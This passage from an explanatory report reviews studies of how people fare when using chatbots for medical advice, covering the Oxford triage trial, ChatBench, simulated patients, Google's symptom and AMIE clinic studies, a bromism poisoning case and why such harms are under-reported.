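The choice of care matters more for harm, and the four groups didn't differ significantly on it. Overall, 43% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and all four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had. The trial is evidence that chatbots didn't help people choose care, even though two of the three models did clearly better alone than with their users. It doesn't show that chatbots led people to worse decisions about care than a search engine did.

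The GPT-4o group was still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answers got lost

Some correct answers were lost because users left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 the user began by giving only part of the information needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

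Small omissions could change the advice completely. Two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In another, a model advised a user in the UK to call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

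The larger drop in accuracy came after the model had given a right answer. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points below the models' rate alone. The share of users who named one in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower. In *SymptomAI*, a later Google study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) attribute the Oxford result largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from laypeople, but by these figures that accounts for less than half of the total drop.

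The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so users could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. When the researchers asked users to justify their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used the better method of holding back a symptom and later using it to test the model's suggestion.

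The drop in correctly named conditions was probably somewhat smaller than it looks. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had an advantage, and people named only a few. The choice of care doesn't have this problem because everyone had to pick one option.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the matching questions with the results of that model's users.

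The models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care, as expected from a multiple-choice exam. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, which is a more serious problem for using the exam to predict how users will do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

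Random error accounts for some of the missing correlation, because two noisy measurements will correlate weakly even when the things they measure are closely related. Only six of the exam questions were about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, so a single question could move a score by 10 to 17 points. The results those scores were compared with came from about 60 responses per model and scenario, so they had a margin of error of up to 13 points.

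Matching the test more closely to the users' task didn't improve prediction much, though. The models' own answers to the scenarios amount to an ideal benchmark, because they cover the same cases and the same question about care that users faced. GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 on this test, but neither model's users chose care significantly better than the control group.

Evaluators who can't afford human participants sometimes have a language model play the patient. The researchers also tried this, using GPT-4o in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the real users did. The next table shows how well the simulated patients' score on a scenario predicted the real users' score. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than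 on another, real users did too. A slope of 0 would mean no relationship.

| Model giving advice | Choosing care | Naming conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for choosing care are hard to interpret because the simulated patients behaved so alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Real users' scores were less extreme, and this difference alone would pull the slope below 1 even if both groups found the same scenarios difficult. The simulation might therefore help rank scenarios by how hard it is to choose the right care. There is no sign that it predicts how well real users name conditions, though the margins of error are wide.

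*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people, in this case for testing AI agents that carry out tasks. Its participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

### A benchmark that picked the better model

Benchmarks did somewhat better in an experiment at Microsoft Research. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, answer each question 50 times without a user. In the main study, 650 paid participants answered some questions by themselves and others after chatting with one of the models. Participants earned a ten-cent bonus for each right answer.

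When the models had to answer with a single letter, as they do on many leaderboards, the models' accuracy differed from their users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer freely cut this difference to 10 points. (Answer format also affected the measured results in the dispute over ChatGPT Health's triage advice.) Across individual questions, the correlation between the accuracy of the models' free answers and that of their users' answers was about 0.45. If users had done as well as the model on each question, the correlation would have been about 0.9, with only random error keeping it below 1.

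GPT-4o scored higher than Llama on the benchmark and also led to more accurate answers with users, but the difference was much smaller with users. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate when the models were tested alone. The difference was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among people who first tried the question themselves.

Chang and colleagues give two reasons for the discrepancy. Users left out parts of the question, which lowered their results with both models. They also sometimes recognised mistakes in the model's reasoning, which helped more with Llama because Llama made more mistakes. In maths, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o did alone. Chatting with a model can therefore help, at least when the user has the whole question on the screen and can copy it.

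The experiment also gives some reason to think simulated users could be useful. After the researchers trained one on part of their real conversations, its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions rose by more than 20 percentage points, though this training still requires a large number of real conversations.

### Weak points in the inference

The Oxford trial is the best evidence here that benchmarks don't predict how well people do with medical advice, but it compared only three models. Three models can be ranked in six orders, so a benchmark with no predictive value would rank them correctly by chance one time in six.

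Detecting a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 between exam scores and user outcomes takes about 29 models. The Oxford participants received £2.25 each, so testing each of the 29 models with 300 people would cost only about £20,000, plus fees and computing. However, the models' scores would have to differ enough. The strongest recent models score within a fraction of a point of each other on MedQA, so their MedQA scores can't predict differences in their users' outcomes.

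The participants were also acting out written scenarios, which could bias the result in either direction. They could reread their symptoms or copy them into the chat, which real patients can't do. But they felt no pain or fear, and they couldn't answer questions about anything the scenario left out. Someone whose own headache had started within a second might be more likely to mention how suddenly it came on.

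All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound for this reason, and say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to users. They plausibly could, because a newer model might ask when the headache started. A more fluent model might also persuade people more often when it is wrong.

The trial measured decisions, and a wrong decision doesn't always injure anyone. Seeing a doctor about a cold and staying at home with a clot in the lung each count as one wrong answer. The 43% therefore can't be converted into a rate of harm without severity weights and some idea of what people do next, since many would change their minds as they got worse.

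### Newer models and real symptoms

Breda and colleagues avoided the acting problem by studying people who were actually ill. From June 2025 to April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their own symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini models. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot. In one, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. In the other four, the model interviewed the user before giving its final assessment, using either doctors' standard questions or its own.

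Of these users, 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a health-care provider. For 517 of them, clinicians checked whether the diagnosis was among the chatbot's first five suggestions. The suggestions included the diagnosis in 78% of cases for the two versions that used doctors' questions and 72% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of these four versions was significantly more accurate than the version led by the user, by about 28% on average.

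This evidence from real patients supports one part of the Oxford explanation. People who decide what to mention leave out information the model needs, and questions from the model can recover some of it. According to Breda and colleagues, users still lead the conversation in all the major consumer chatbots.

Other clinicians also received the transcripts, and their lists of diagnoses were less accurate than the chatbot's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians because they couldn't ask questions of their own.

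The study doesn't address the larger loss at Oxford, which came after the model had given a relevant answer. The study scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users believed or did. A user whose correct diagnosis was fourth on the list counts as a success even if they settled on the first.

Only people who had seen a health-care provider could report a diagnosis, so the sample omits anyone who felt falsely reassured and stayed at home, the group that matters most here. The researchers found that people who reported a diagnosis closely resembled the rest in age, sex and weight, and were fairly similar in the kind of illness the chatbot had suggested. This comparison is useful, but it wouldn't reveal the problem, because it relies on the chatbot's own suggestions, whose accuracy is being tested.

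Another Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two versions of an assistant designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the assistants' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than the plain chatbot's, and about as safe. Users of the assistants also said they felt better prepared, but they reported this immediately after the conversation, before an appointment could show whether they were.

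Researchers continue to test the newest models without users. For example, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 written cases to six chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. None of these newer studies compares a model alone with people using it to choose their care, so they can't show whether the gap found at Oxford has closed. The gap has probably narrowed for assistants that interview the patient, but the 2024 figures for people choosing among an assistant's suggestions have not been updated.

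### A clinic study with 98 patients

Google also tested AMIE, a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5, at a primary care clinic in Boston from April to November 2025 (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). Patients who had booked an urgent visit first had a text conversation with AMIE, which asked about their symptoms and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. Of the 114 patients who started the conversation, 100 finished it, and 98 of those went to their appointment.

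A physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing. They had to stop it if they saw a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Nobody had to. On three occasions, the physician did say something to the patient. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. (Live Well News, in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), gives a higher figure, with physicians correcting or adding to as many as six conversations.)

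Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven suggestions included that diagnosis in 90% of cases. It was among the first three in 75% and first in 56%. Clinicians also compared AMIE's plans for tests and treatment with plans written by doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

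The 90% may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. The patients' doctors had AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis. An unsure doctor might have recorded a diagnosis from the list, which would then count as correct for AMIE. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the unconfirmed cases, but this could also be because those illnesses were easier to diagnose.

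The absence of stops is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. The study had no comparison group, and after 100 conversations without a stop, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Clinic staff had already filtered out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Patients also needed good English and a computer, because AMIE didn't run on phones in this study.

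The patients also had two independent checks that most chatbot users lack. The physician who watched the conversation corrected any errors as soon as it ended, and every patient had an appointment within five days. The study shows that the arrangement as a whole worked well, so the results can't be credited to the chatbot alone. It can't show what these patients would have done at home with only AMIE's list, because none of them had to decide whether to see a doctor.

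### A documented poisoning

Published reports of injuries are more direct evidence of harm than any of these trials. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him under a psychiatric order. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, compared with a normal upper limit of 7.3 mg.

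The man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt for three months with sodium bromide bought online. He recovered during a three-week stay.

It is less certain what he read on ChatGPT, because his doctors never saw the conversation. Judging by the dates, he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The doctors think he read that bromide can replace chloride for some other purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, bromide was among the answers. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

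A benchmark might well have marked that reply correct, because bromide does replace chloride in some uses. The danger arose because the assistant didn't warn the man or ask him a follow-up question. He had studied nutrition at college, which may have made him more willing to experiment.

People use OpenAI's services to diagnose and treat health conditions, even though the company's terms say they are not meant for that. A spokesperson pointed Live Science to those terms when asked about the case in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

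Chatbots may no longer make this specific mistake. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four current chatbots, and none repeated it (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*). Illingworth considers omissions the remaining problem. This was an informal test of a famous case, so it provides little evidence about substances that haven't been in the news.

### Why undetected errors go unreported

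The bromide case reached a medical journal because several unlikely things happened. The illness was rare enough that doctors had to search for a cause and consult poison control specialists. The man at first said he took no medicines or supplements, and he explained the bromide only once he was getting better. His doctors then chose to publish the case, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, reproduced it.

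Most injuries from bad chatbot advice would look ordinary. Someone who stays at home with a blood clot because a chatbot suggested it was a pulled muscle arrives at hospital in the same state as anyone else who waited too long. The doctor has no reason to ask about a chatbot, and the patient may not mention it or may have died.

The number of published reports can fall while the harm grows. Suppose an assistant seriously harms 1,000 people, someone traces 5% of the cases back to it, and a tenth of those are published, which makes five reports. If a later version harms 2,000 people, but its advice is more plausible and so someone traces only 1% of the cases, the same publication rate gives two reports.

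Reports of harm are useful for discovering kinds of error that nobody thought to test. They can't show how often an assistant causes harm, because nobody knows how many cases went undiscovered or how many people the same assistant sent to hospital in time. With as many users as ChatGPT has, even a very safe assistant would produce some reports of serious harm, and a dangerous one might produce only a few more.

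Hospitals could get a better estimate by asking every emergency patient whether they had consulted an assistant, what it advised, and whether they would share the conversation. This would include cases in which nobody suspected the assistant, but it would still miss people who never reach a hospital.

A randomised trial could measure the harm directly, but it would have to be large. Suppose serious harm follows one in 1,000 illnesses when people use their usual sources and two in 1,000 when they use an assistant. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Breda and colleagues enrolled 40,000 people through an app, so a trial of this size may be feasible. However, about two-thirds of those people never finished a conversation.

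### Blind users, children and readers of translations

The Oxford and Microsoft participants were general samples of adults, so their results may not carry over to people who can't see the source, can't read it or are too young to judge it. None of the studies of those groups described earlier makes the same comparison. Some score several models on blind people's photographs or videos but don't measure what users do with the answers. Others measure what users do, but with only one assistant. The two-week diary study of blind users tested only GPT-4o, and the experiments with pupils used one chatbot at a time.

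Translation research offers something closer to a comparison between an automated score and users' decisions, and it shows that similar accuracy can come from very different decisions. Ki and colleagues' automated AskQE rule and the people who used the AskQE table were each right about three-quarters of the time. The rule accepted almost every translation, while the people rejected most of the unsafe ones. The rule and the people were also tested on different sentences, so even the similar totals are a coincidence.

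Accuracy may predict outcomes better for users who can't check answers than for those who can. In the Microsoft experiment, the difference between the two models shrank partly because people caught some of the weaker model's mistakes. A 25-point difference would shrink to 7.5 points if users corrected 70% of all errors, but would stay the same if they corrected none.

The argument that benchmark scores predict harm holds only if the test uses the photographs and questions that blind users send, and it ignores how severe the harm is. It also still needs testing, which would be fairly easy. Researchers could collect ten assistants' answers to the same photographs from blind people, play them to blind participants, and have each participant choose between two empty medicine boxes. They could then compare each assistant's benchmark score with how often participants chose the wrong box. The same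 design would work for a leaflet translated by ten systems, with readers saying what they would take and when. For children, researchers could measure what they still believe a week later, as long as someone then tells them the right answer.
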